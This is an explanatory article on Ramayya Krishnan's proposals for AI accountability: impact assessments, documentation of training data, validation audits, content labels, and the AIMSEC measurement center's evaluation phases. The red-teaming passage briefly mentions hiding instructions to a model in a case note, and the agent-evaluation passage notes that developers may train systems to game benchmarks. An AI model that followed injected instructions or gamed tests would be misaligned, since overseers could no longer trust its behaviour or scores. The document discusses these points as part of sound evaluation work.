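# Ramayya Krishnan on trustworthy AI and a "trust infrastructure"

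## Krishnan's background and the January 2023 accountability memo

Ramayya Krishnan is a professor of management science and information systems at Carnegie Mellon University who has advised the US government on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his advice concerns what must be in place before a hospital, an employer or a member of the public can sensibly trust an AI system that somebody else built. He thinks developers should document what they make, independent parties should check the documents, agreed tests should measure performance, and a standing organisation should collect reports of failures and spread the fixes. In 2023 he called the standing organisation a "trust infrastructure".

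Any "Krishnan framework" has to be pieced together from separate documents, some of which he co-wrote. The main ones are a January 2023 policy memo, his Senate testimony that September, the publications of a measurement center he directs, and a proposal for a team that would respond to AI failures.

### Career and advisory roles

Krishnan came to AI policy from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex organisations and systems well. According to the World Economic Forum's biography *Ramayya Krishnan*, he has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering, a master's in industrial engineering and operations research, and a doctorate in management science and information systems. He joined Carnegie Mellon in 1988, became known for research on electronic commerce and information risk, and in 2019 served as president of INFORMS, a scholarly society for operations research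 and analytics. SCAI's *Professor Ramayya Krishnan* lists "systemic errors arising from correlated risks in AI systems" among his more recent interests. For example, if a thousand employers screened applicants with the same model, a flaw in it would lead all of them to turn away the same people.

Krishnan led the Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon's school of information systems and public policy, for 16 years. Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, succeeded him as dean on 1 July 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. He was also the founding faculty director of the Block Center for Technology and Society, which the university opened in 2019 to study how new technologies affect work and public life. He gave up that post in July 2025 too. When the university announced the change, it said he would keep his professorship and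 continue working with AIMSEC, the AI measurement center it runs with a federal agency. By November 2025, CMU Portugal's *CMU scholar Ramayya Krishnan participates in the Responsible AI Forum 2025* listed him as Dean Emeritus, though some online biographies still call him dean.

Krishnan's best-known government role began in April 2022, when the Commerce Department named him one of the first 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, as The Piper's *Personal Mention* (2022) reported. Congress required the committee by law. Under the statute, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, it advises the president on many subjects, including who is responsible when an AI system violates existing law, but it cannot make rules. Krishnan chaired its group on AI futures and, from 2023, a Defense Department academic council on responsible AI, according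 to his speaker's biography for WITS, an information systems conference.

It is unclear whether he still sits on the committee. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) sets a usual term of three years, so an appointment from April 2022 would have run out in spring 2025 unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed it. According to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), the committee voted on 28 January 2025 for a draft report to the incoming Trump administration. In July 2026, NIST's official committee page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, showed no scheduled meetings and offered the names of current members only on request.

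The charter also requires members who mention their seat in a personal statement to add that the views are their own. It bars subcommittees, such as the one on law enforcement, from advising the government directly; the full committee has to agree on their recommendations first. Because a committee report contains what up to 35 members could accept, it is weak evidence of what any one member, including Krishnan, thinks.

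### NIST's framework and some basic terms

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports the committee, and Krishnan's proposals refer to it repeatedly. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. On 26 January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a set of slides, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

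NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary. Its opening part describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases under control. The rest sets out four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose an employer buys software that screens résumés. Governing means setting the company's general rules for AI and deciding who is accountable for the software. This function runs through every stage, while the other three apply to the particular system. Mapping means working out the context, including what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means assessing those risks, for instance by comparing how often the software wrongly rejects older and younger applicants. Managing means deciding which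 risks matter most and acting on them, perhaps by having a recruiter read every rejected application.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI risk framework. NIST describes version 1.0 as under revision on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. Recent NIST documents on "SI incidents" therefore cover what Krishnan and most other people call AI incidents.

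Documentation, measurement, auditing and incident reporting all produce evidence about an AI system, but they differ in who supplies it and when. The résumé software's developer documents it by writing down what data went into it, what it is for and where it tends to fail. Anyone with access can measure it by running it on test applications and counting the errors. In an audit, an independent party checks the developer's claims, using the documents, new measurements or both. Incident reporting begins once the software is in use. For example, an employer finds that it has been rejecting everyone with a gap in their work history, and tells an organisation that can warn other customers.

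An incident here is a failure or harm that has already happened. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes cyberattacks on AI systems as incidents, along with harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident, such as a wording trick that gets any résumé a high score.

In a 2023 request for public comment, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said such work should provide "assurance," meaning reliable evidence for people outside the company that a system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. None of these activities determines how safe a system must be. For example, somebody must choose a maximum error rate before an auditor can check the software against it.

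### The memo's diagnosis

Carnegie Mellon University's *Toward AI Accountability* (2023) is a five-page brief urging the federal government to regulate AI before harm occurs. It came from the Block Center and the Responsible AI initiative, a university-wide program housed at the center. The initiative began in April 2022, according to WESA's *CMU dean to help launch new federal artificial intelligence initiative* (2022). Krishnan is one of the memo's 14 co-authors, who are listed alphabetically, so no passage can be credited to him alone. Some of it may well reflect his colleagues' interests more than his own. At least five of the 14 have profiles at the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, and the opening recommendation, that affected people should help choose a system's objectives and evaluate its behaviour, is a natural concern of that field.

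The co-authors borrowed their definition of AI from the draft of NIST's framework. The definition covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, generates predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That includes credit-scoring models as well as chatbots. Because the definition is so broad, it matters a great deal how the rules separate risky systems from harmless ones.

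They argue against relying on industry to regulate itself mainly because self-regulation "tends to address harms after they are realized". They say existing law is also reactive, covers only particular domains, and focuses more on outcomes than on how companies build their systems. Businesses have no precise process to follow, and some have exploited the ambiguity. The lack of guidance also rewards companies for overstating what their systems can do.

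They then explain why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for AI. One reason is the "many hands" problem, which they note also affects ordinary software. When the résumé software wrongly rejects an applicant, the cause may lie with whoever collected the training data, the statisticians who built the model, the employer's purchasing department, or the way a recruiter used the score. Each can blame the others, and each may be partly right. The co-authors therefore want accountability to cover the whole system, including the organisation around it. Checking each component separately would miss failures caused by how sound components fit together.

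Another reason is that trained models are hard to explain. A machine-learning model extracts statistical patterns from data, and nobody can readily translate those patterns into meaningful language. Finding out why a model makes an error, or whether it delivers a promised benefit, takes intensive testing. The co-authors add that long-term harms, such as environmental costs or new barriers for disabled users, are hard to foresee because they are often diffuse and change over time.

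This diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the memo's demand that agencies require developers to use "understandable objectives and models". If the most capable models cannot be explained, that rule would either bar them from regulated uses or, read loosely, add little. The argument for testing is stronger, because a regulator can count a model's errors without knowing what causes them.

The brief also provides little evidence. The co-authors assert that a dependable system of checks will give a country a competitive advantage because people will trust and adopt its AI. That is possible, but they offer no comparison of countries or industries to support it, and a company facing the cost of an audit might reasonably ask for such a comparison.

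### The remedies

The central proposal would require a system's developer or user to complete an impact assessment before deployment, giving a structured account of whom the system may affect and how. The co-authors want common federal standards and templates so that agencies do not each invent their own. They cite the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a precedent. The precedent is narrower than they suggest, since the GDPR requires such assessments only for high-risk uses of personal data, not for AI in general.

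Regulators would examine both how a system is developed and the finished product, ideally through separate mechanisms, because either check alone can miss problems. A careful team can still produce résumé software that fails on kinds of applicants the team never tested it on, and software that passes a test may have come from a process so haphazard that the next version will fail. Developers would also state what their systems are for and how well they perform under defined conditions, and monitoring would continue after release.

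The Carnegie Mellon University memo would make audits mandatory for systems above a certain level of risk. It puts the burden of producing reliable evidence on industry, but in return it would keep audits "highly protected" to guard trade secrets and sensitive data. The public would see ratings of how well companies comply with federal guidelines. To support this, the memo links to research on what happened after outsiders publicly named commercial AI products with biased results. The memo's arrangement requires more trust than that kind of exposure does, because if the audit stays confidential, a job applicant who sees a good rating has to trust the auditor and whoever turned the findings into a grade.

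To carry out this work, the co-authors call for money to train auditors and build their tools, and for more technical staff at NIST and at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Because the government cannot match private salaries, they suggest requiring recipients of federal research grants to spend a limited part of their time helping agencies. This is a cheap way to get expertise, but part-time academics would be at a disadvantage against a company's full-time engineers and lawyers.

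### Who would set the threshold

The co-authors write that audits should be mandatory "above a defined risk threshold" but do not say who would define it. The omission matters because the threshold determines which companies must be audited.

NIST has the technical knowledge, but its framework is voluntary and deliberately neutral between uses, and it would need new authority to set a binding limit. The FTC can enforce rules, but deciding how many wrongful rejections are tolerable in hiring, or how many missed diagnoses in medicine, goes well beyond its usual work. Regulators in each sector know those fields better, but if each set its own limit, the result could resemble the domain-by-domain patchwork that the co-authors criticise. Congress could set the limit itself, but a number written into law might soon become outdated as the technology changes.

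The developer will usually know the most about a new system, so its impact assessment is the obvious document for deciding which systems need an audit. But if nobody checks how developers rate their own risk, that decision is left to self-regulation, which the memo was supposed to replace. A workable version would need an outside body with the power to reject an assessment. A short brief can fairly leave the choice of that body to legislators, but it could have included the requirement for one.

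### Liability and the stated use

One of the limits the co-authors propose would restrict liability to "harms resulting from intended use as defined by the AI developer". This is attractive because a developer should not have to pay for every reckless thing a customer does, and because a definite boundary lets developers estimate their costs and users know what to expect.

The problem is that the developer decides which uses count as intended. Suppose that listing automatic rejection as an intended use of the résumé software would add $1 million in sales but $3 million in expected damages. The company then leaves it out and describes the product as an aid for recruiters. If customers will use the software to reject people automatically anyway, the company loses almost no sales by leaving that use out, so even a small expected claim is reason enough not to list it. The harm to applicants is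 the same either way, but the cost shifts from the developer to the employer if the law holds the employer liable, and otherwise to the applicants.

Regulators and large customers could push against this. The memo calls for clear standards on how developers state intended uses, and a regulator could use them to reject a description that no real customer would follow. Large customers might refuse to buy software that leaves them with all the liability. These checks are weakest when the customer is small or when the injured person, such as a job applicant, did not choose the software. A narrow statement can also be honest and useful if the developer has tested the system for only one purpose and takes steps to confine it to that purpose.

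Tying liability to foreseeable use would remove most of the incentive. Liability under American product law often depends on whether a manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated a misuse, and the continuous monitoring that the co-authors recommend would show developers how customers actually use their systems. As written, the rule also worsens the problem with the threshold. The memo bases its testing and monitoring standards on the risk of the use case, so if the developer's own description determined the use case, a narrow description could both reduce the company's liability and put its product below the threshold for a mandatory audit.

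## The 2023 Senate testimony on documentation, audits and content labels

On 12 September 2023 Krishnan testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on transparency in AI. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the senators wanted to know what Congress should require of the companies behind such systems. Krishnan said he was speaking for himself, not for the national advisory committee, so his statement is better evidence of his own views than the January memo, which was not his alone.

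In his *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data Security* (2023), Krishnan asked Congress to make federal agencies use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and to make developers document their training data, obtain validation reports for high-stakes systems and label the content their models generate. He also asked for a team to respond to AI failures. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also includes his replies to senators, the testimony of three other witnesses and several critical letters from think tanks.

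### The AI pipeline

Krishnan divides AI development into training data, models and applications. He calls this the AI pipeline and credits the idea to 2023 work with Kartik Hosanagar, a professor at the Wharton School. Different companies often control different parts of the pipeline, so the company that sells an application may know little about the model inside.

An emergency department might buy a triage tool that uses the nurse's notes and each patient's vital signs to rank everyone in the waiting room by urgency. The small medical software company that makes the tool might have licensed a large language model from an AI lab and trained it further on records of 400,000 past visits to three city hospitals. The company would know those records well but have little idea what text the lab used to build the original model, and the emergency department would see only the ranking.

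Krishnan said that companies in the lab's position, the leading vendors of closed models, disclosed neither where their training data came from nor how they carried out "alignment", the training meant to reduce toxic or harmful answers. He thought this secrecy threatened privacy and security, let companies use copyrighted work without paying for it, and hid the causes of biased or unreliable results. If the triage tool kept ranking women with heart attacks too low, the hospital could not tell whether the cause was the lab's data, its alignment methods or the 400,000 visits.

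His specific demands address only part of this complaint. They would require vendors to document their data but not to describe their alignment methods.

### The risk framework in federal agencies

Krishnan wanted every federal agency to use the AI RMF when designing, developing, buying, using or managing AI. If the emergency department belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, its staff would have to work through the framework before buying the triage tool, and the software company would have to answer their questions to make the sale. Because the government is a large customer, this could change what vendors offer other customers.

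This was his least controversial demand. Senator Jerry Moran said at the hearing that he had written an amendment to the annual defence bill with the same aim. Victoria Espinel, the head of BSA, a trade association for business software companies, supported using the framework in government purchasing. Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies more broadly, said his group had urged the administration to explore putting it into federal contracts.

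Krishnan did not say who would check that agencies had used the framework properly. An agency could also follow every step and still buy a bad tool, since the framework sets no limit on errors. In a written answer in the Senate Commerce Committee record, he pointed to the framework's "profiles", versions adapted to particular uses, as a way to set acceptable risk thresholds. This goes further than the January memo, but someone still has to choose the thresholds that a profile records.

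### Documenting the training data

Under Krishnan's proposal, developers would document where their data came from, whether each source was public or private, and what rights they had to use the data. They would also name the standards they used to look for bias and show their analysis. Website owners could refuse automated collection through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid, and data owners could withdraw material that a developer had already collected. Congress would require a standard format for the documentation, and a trusted third party, such as an auditor, would verify it.

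He compared the result to a nutrition label. Nutrition labels work because the government sets the format, so a shopper can compare two cereals line by line. A laboratory can also buy a box and measure the salt without the manufacturer's help, and medical research links salt to blood pressure.

AI lacked all of these in 2023. Many developers published "model cards", short documents describing a model's data, uses and limits. Strayer praised them at the hearing as fairly full explanations, but Krishnan wrote afterwards that they described the data only in general terms and followed no standard template. An outsider cannot find out everything that went into a model by measuring the finished product, so an auditor would need the developer's files. Even a perfect list of contents is a poor guide to how a model will behave. A nurse who knows that 8 percent of the 400,000 visits involved patients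 over 80 still does not know how well the tool ranks an 80-year-old.

A patient with chest pain won't study a data sheet, but the label would still help the software company choose between two labs. Strayer made the related point that disclosure rules should depend on who will read the disclosure.

Krishnan's other comparison was to audited financial statements. Financial audits depend on shared accounting rules, outside records such as bank statements, and licensed auditors who can lose their licence or be sued. Even so, companies pay their own auditors, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a regulator to oversee the auditors of public companies. Krishnan named no equivalent for AI and did not say who would license or pay the auditors.

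Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized this comparison in a letter to the subcommittee. He wrote that the numbers in an accounting ledger "either add up or don't", while no metric gives the scientifically correct amount of privacy or safety. Accounting is less mechanical than he suggests, since an auditor must also judge, for example, how many of a bank's loans will never be repaid. Some of the data documentation also resembles a ledger, because an auditor could match the hospitals' signed permissions against the records in the software company's files.

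His objection is stronger for bias. Espinel's written testimony described a real algorithm that hospitals used to find patients who needed urgent care. It used past health care costs to estimate future need. Less money had been spent on Black patients because they had historically had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. If the triage company made the same mistake, its documents could be complete and accurate, and an auditor could confirm every source and permission, but the tool would still rank some patients too low. To catch the error, someone would have to compare its scores with how sick the patients actually were.

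Documenting rights is hard for a different reason. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticises a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data, arguing that this information often does not exist. The three hospitals can say who controls their records, but a lab that has collected billions of web pages would have to mark many of them "unknown". Such a label would be honest and somewhat informative, but Krishnan did not say whether a lab could keep selling a model whose label was mostly unknowns.

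### Validation before deployment

The validation report would cover a system's performance. Krishnan wanted Congress to direct NIST to write standards for fields such as health care, recruiting and criminal justice. The standards would set out how a developer states the system's intended use, which measures and test data apply, and how monitoring continues after release. An auditor would use them to evaluate the system and provide assurance before anyone deployed it.

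Suppose the triage company says its tool is for ranking adults in city emergency departments, with a nurse making the final decision. The auditor tests it on 10,000 visits not used in its training. In 500 of them the patient was critically ill, and the tool put 475 of those patients in the most urgent group, so it caught 95 percent and missed 25. But suppose 50 of the 500 were over 80, and the tool missed 15 of them. It then caught only 70 percent of the oldest patients, compared with about 98 percent of the others. A good standard would require the auditor to report both figures.

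Krishnan asked for a report and for the auditor's assurance. He did not set a minimum score or say whether either figure should count as a pass, and he named nobody with the power to keep a poor system out of a hospital.

He compared the report to the work of an "underwriters lab", a reference to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods in the United States since the 1890s. Its testers follow detailed written standards. A toaster tested in the lab behaves like the ones sold in shops, and inspectors visit factories to check that production has not changed. Retailers, insurers and local building inspectors often insist on the company's mark, so manufacturers have a strong reason to submit their products even where no law requires it.

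A triage tool's performance varies more than a toaster's. The tool may do worse in a rural hospital than in the city hospitals that supplied the auditor's test data, and it may get worse over time as the patients change. The lab could also update the underlying model a month after the audit, leaving the hospital with a version nobody had tested. Thierer warned that developers update some systems weekly or even daily, and that many audits would be obsolete before they were finished. The continuous monitoring Krishnan proposed partly addresses this, but he did not say which changes would require a new report.

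The commercial pressure behind the Underwriters Laboratories mark would be easier to reproduce. A hospital's malpractice insurer could refuse to cover AI tools that lack a validation report, and most vendors would then get one.

Krishnan also did not fully define "high stakes". When Senator Todd Young asked for clear cases, he named autonomous vehicles, health care, hiring and housing, and described situations in which AI allocates scarce resources and mistakes could harm people or society. That description covers a triage tool, because a doctor's time is scarce. Espinel's definition was narrower in one respect, because it covered systems that determine eligibility for things such as jobs, credit or health care. A vendor could argue that its triage tool falls outside this definition because it only decides who goes first.

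### Labels on generated content

Krishnan wanted all models that generate content, open or closed, to label it, and their developers to provide a tool that detects the label. The label would combine a watermark (a signal in the content) with provenance information (a record of where a file came from and how people or software have changed it). He was worried about deepfakes, artists' livelihoods and students passing off AI work as their own. He added that developers need labels too, because training new models on large amounts of unrecognised AI output could affect their performance.

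Krishnan acknowledged that text was still difficult to watermark, so the demand for content labels would do little for the hospital, where the triage tool produces a ranking and perhaps a written summary. He told Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the hearing, that people should know when they are interacting with an AI system, but this may not cover a patient in the waiting room, who interacts only with the nurse.

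Senator Ted Cruz asked in writing how often the best existing tools wrongly identified authentic images as AI-generated. Krishnan gave no figure. He restated his proposal, said that methods for spotting unlabelled fakes were constantly improving, and listed four papers. His answer rests on a fair distinction between reading a label and guessing whether an unlabelled image is fake. But a forger will try to avoid or remove the label, so the error rate of detection tools matters a great deal.

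In other written answers, he accepted that some open-source models would never comply. He said voluntary adoption by all the major developers would be "a major step forward", though this would be much weaker than the law he had asked for. He also wanted an enforceable code of conduct for synthetic media, with a lead agency such as the Federal Election Commission for election material, but did not say what the code should forbid.

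Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, supported labels but warned senators about their limits. Provenance information shows how a video was made, but a carefully documented video can still mislead. A citizen journalist might omit the information for safety, and a state broadcaster might attach it to propaganda. Gregory therefore wanted labels to record how people had used AI without identifying them. This fits with Krishnan's proposal, which he said was neutral about the content itself.

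### Disagreements over who should check

Espinel wanted legislation almost as much as Krishnan did, but she wanted companies to assess themselves. Companies that develop or use high-risk AI would run risk management programs, have their own staff write annual impact assessments, and publicly certify that they had done so. She argued in the Senate Commerce Committee record that internal teams can consider information that would be hard to show outsiders without exposing trade secrets or private data.

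That is a real advantage, but a buyer who doubts the triage company's honesty gains little from the company's own certificate. Krishnan's outside auditor addresses that problem better. Espinel's plan also puts duties on the organisation that uses the system, which Krishnan's mostly leaves out. These duties matter because only the hospital can notice that tired night staff have stopped questioning the tool's rankings. A sensible law could combine the two plans.

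Strayer wanted Congress to look first for gaps in existing law, including civil rights law and product liability, and to legislate only where it found them. He also said regulators could not apply rules effectively until there were specific standards for measuring and evaluating models. Krishnan would presumably agree about the standards, since he wanted NIST to write them. Unlike Strayer, he wanted them followed by a mandatory check before deployment, whereas a liability claim over the triage tool would normally begin after it had harmed a patient.

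Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation, raised another criticism. She wrote in her statement that the AI RMF was no "silver bullet", because many aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness, do not reduce to objective metrics. Krishnan did not respond to this in his written answers. His proposals suggest he never expected the framework to be enough, since he also asked for audits, validation and an incident team. But Omaar's point about fairness applies to those as well. If the triage tool could catch more patients over 80 only by missing more younger ones, a validation report could count the patients missed in each group, but the hospital could not use it to determine which result was fairer.

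Omaar also warned that making systems more explainable can make them less accurate. This warning applies less to Krishnan's testimony, which relies on testing and does not repeat the January memo's demand for understandable models.

Senator Peter Welch asked whether spreading AI regulation across many agencies was the best approach. Krishnan replied that existing regulators, such as those for employment and consumer finance, should oversee AI in their own fields, with more money and expertise. He said a new commission should coordinate policy and deal with foreign governments. He did not say which agency would act on a bad validation report from a hospital.

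### What had become law by late 2026

Krishnan's demands made more progress in the states than in Washington. Moran and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2023 to make agencies use the AI RMF, but it expired with that Congress. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to write impact assessments, which serves some of the same aims. Sentiment in Washington was against new rules for private companies. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), leading AI executives met President Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed a plan that favoured self-regulation over government oversight.

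California came closest to Krishnan's content label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. It applies to almost anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California. These providers must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio where technically feasible, and offer a free tool for checking them. The law does not cover text, which Krishnan had called the difficult case. If a provider knows that a licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. But providers have no duty to look for such changes, so a forger could make them unnoticed.

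The state's training-data law, AB 2013, is a weaker version of his nutrition label. As Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal explain in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), developers must make disclosures in 12 categories, including data sources and intellectual property status. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model, as the triage company did. But it requires only high-level summaries, which no auditor has to verify. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court heard from the company on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

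California has also begun to create recognised auditors, which Krishnan's comparison with accounting depends on. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations, while AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not audit the controls and systems that companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. Espinel's group, BSA, opposed them, saying California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. The governor's office called the laws the first of their kind, but WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

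These two laws mostly govern who may audit, while other legislation specifies which systems need an audit. For example, SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. California's approach for hospitals differs from Krishnan's validation report. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), new laws protect clinicians' right to use their own judgment when working with AI tools and place some duties on the tools' developers.

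The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers more of his list than any of these state laws. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and respect copyright owners' opt-outs, and the act's labelling rule covers text. The act also classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the software company would have to document and test its tool before selling it in Europe. But for most high-risk uses, developers may assess their own systems, which is closer to Espinel's approach than to Krishnan's. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as triage.

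## The Carnegie Mellon and NIST center for measuring AI systems

Since 2024, Krishnan has led research at the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), which Carnegie Mellon runs with NIST. The validation reports he proposed to the Senate depend on the quality of the tests behind them, and the center tries to improve those tests.

### Why audits need a science of measurement

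An auditor can use a test score only if the test measures what the developer claims. Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of mathematical reasoning in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A developer tests a model on maths problems and announces that it reasons well. But the model may have memorised similar problems, so the score supports only the narrower claim that it answers those test problems correctly. Specialists call the match between a test and the concept it is meant to measure "construct validity".

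*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) tells policymakers to ask what the claim is, what the evaluators tested, and whether the two match. It shows how people use GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. Academics make similar mistakes. In the talk *The Missing Science of AI Evaluation*, Kapoor (2026) reported that flawed evaluations in AI-based science had led to overoptimistic claims in hundreds of published papers.

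A valid test can still cover too few cases. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, an error rate of 5 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of cases. Here that is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3.6 and 6.4 percent.

Suppose 100 of the cases come from rural areas and the system gets 5 of them wrong. The error rate is again 5 percent, but the margin is about 4.3 points, so the true rural rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9.3 percent. The formula is rough with so few errors, and an exact method gives about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. The company could accurately report the same error rate for both groups without knowing whether the system works equally well for them. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

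Keller and colleagues write that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. A useful validation standard would have to require error bars and set a minimum number of cases for each group that matters. Collecting those cases costs money, especially for small groups.

### From a workshop to a research center

The collaboration with NIST began before Krishnan's testimony. In July 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Responsible AI initiative held a workshop with the agency on how organisations could apply the AI RMF. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*, the Block Center then offered faculty teams money to pursue ideas from the workshop.

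Six of Krishnan's colleagues wrote it up that November in the Block Center's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*. One case was about cities that use AI to decide which roads to repair first. City employees noticed that their tool tended to favour streets in the wealthiest neighbourhoods, but its developers would not share their code. The six colleagues suggested that governments use purchasing contracts to demand evidence of risk management from such vendors.

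In September 2024 NIST awarded the university $6 million to establish AIMSEC. Krishnan became its lead research coordinator, and the center now calls him its research director. AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* sets out three goals: to advance the science of evaluating and reducing AI risks, to test evaluation methods with outside partners, and to turn the methods that work into software and training.

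The government supplies money, research priorities and NIST's own measurement scientists. The university provides researchers in fields from computer security to health care. Companies and public agencies contribute real uses for testing the methods, in areas that Carnegie Mellon said would include finance, education, transport and energy. Academics often lack access to such uses, because a laboratory has no loan applicants or welfare caseworkers. None of the partners can force a developer to adopt the results, because NIST's standards are voluntary.

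### The four phases of evaluation

AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into scoping the system, testing the model, red teaming and field testing. In a case from the 2023 workshop, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had about 800 beds for nearly 1,000 homeless people and used AI tools to help allocate the beds. A hypothetical county evaluating a new tool of this kind can illustrate the four parts.

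In scoping, the county and the developer settle the tool's purpose, the data it needs and the setting where people will use it. They have to decide what "most in need" means. A tool that predicts who will need emergency hospital care will rank people differently from one that predicts who will stay homeless longest. If the county picks the wrong target, a more accurate model won't help. Scoping can catch that mistake before anyone builds the tool, but it can't show how often the tool will be wrong.

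In model testing, evaluators measure error rates by running the model on past records and comparing its predictions with what happened. AIMSEC uses the results to decide whether to test the model further. A serious limitation is that if someone got a bed and stayed out of hospital, the records don't show whether the bed made the difference. They also contain few examples of people trying to manipulate the new tool.

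Red teaming means trying to make the system fail. A caseworker might discover that leaving one box blank sends an applicant to the bottom of the list, and a security specialist might hide instructions to the model in a case note. Such failures may be too rare or too new to appear in the records. Because red teamers look for cases likely to cause failures, the county cannot conclude from 20 successes in 100 attempts that the tool will fail 20 percent of the time in ordinary use.

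AIMSEC's *Publications* lists a 2025 paper that Krishnan wrote with the health informatics professor Rema Padman and others on whether language models stay consistent over a series of exchanges. A test made up of single questions would miss a model that answers correctly and then changes its answer when the user objects. INFORMS's *Two Heads Are Better Than One Redux* (2025) reports that in an October 2025 lecture Krishnan described using hostile prompts to find the point at which a model's performance drifts or breaks down.

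Field testing brings in the people who will use the tool and those it will affect. Caseworkers might ignore its rankings, or follow them even when they know better. If the county introduced the tool in some offices first and compared them with similar offices, the county could learn whether fewer people ended up in hospital, which it could not learn from the old records. In an abstract for Stanford AIMS Lab's *The AIMS Seminar*, Naveen Raman of Carnegie Mellon similarly argues that health benchmarks fail to predict performance in use because they rest on unstated assumptions about how people will interact with the model. Field tests are slow and expose real people to errors, so it makes sense to do the quicker, safer phases first.

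AIMSEC also wants developers to start collecting evidence much earlier, which it calls a "move to the left" on the project timeline. If developers design a system to be testable and keep the evidence they gather while building it, evaluators can repeat their work more cheaply after each update. This partly answers Thierer's warning that audits would soon be out of date. The developer would produce much of the evidence, however, so an independent auditor would still need to rerun some of the tests.

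### MARS and the testing of agents

On 28 September 2026 AIMSEC introduced MARS, the Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox, an open-source environment for testing AI systems. A sandbox is an isolated space where a program can act without affecting real systems, and "model-agnostic" means that MARS is not tied to one developer's model. AIMSEC also calls MARS a measurement harness, which is software that gives a model tasks and records the results.

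The harness can change a model's score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a failed test may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, and that the wording of prompts and the model's settings are part of what evaluators measure. If one laboratory gives a model ten minutes per task and another gives it one minute, they may report very different abilities. With open-source software, outsiders can find such differences and repeat the test under the same conditions. MARS does not remove the need for scoping, because a test can be repeatable and still be badly chosen.

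MARS competes with Inspect, an established open-source framework from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI has also helped CAISI, NIST's own evaluation group, adopt its sandbox tools. If developers report results from MARS while government evaluators use Inspect, buyers will still struggle to compare the results. AIMSEC could do more good by making MARS and Inspect work together than by winning users from Inspect.

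Shared methods matter even more for agents, AI systems that use tools such as web browsers to pursue a goal over many steps. In October 2025 Carnegie Mellon, the Brookings Institution and the University of California, Berkeley brought together more than 40 experts to discuss how to evaluate agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise the meeting in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* under the motto "we cannot govern what we cannot measure". They say one accuracy score cannot describe an agent whose behaviour varies from run to run, and developers may train systems to do well on a popular benchmark without making them more useful. They recommend testing agents in unfamiliar environments, reporting cost alongside performance, and monitoring agents after release.

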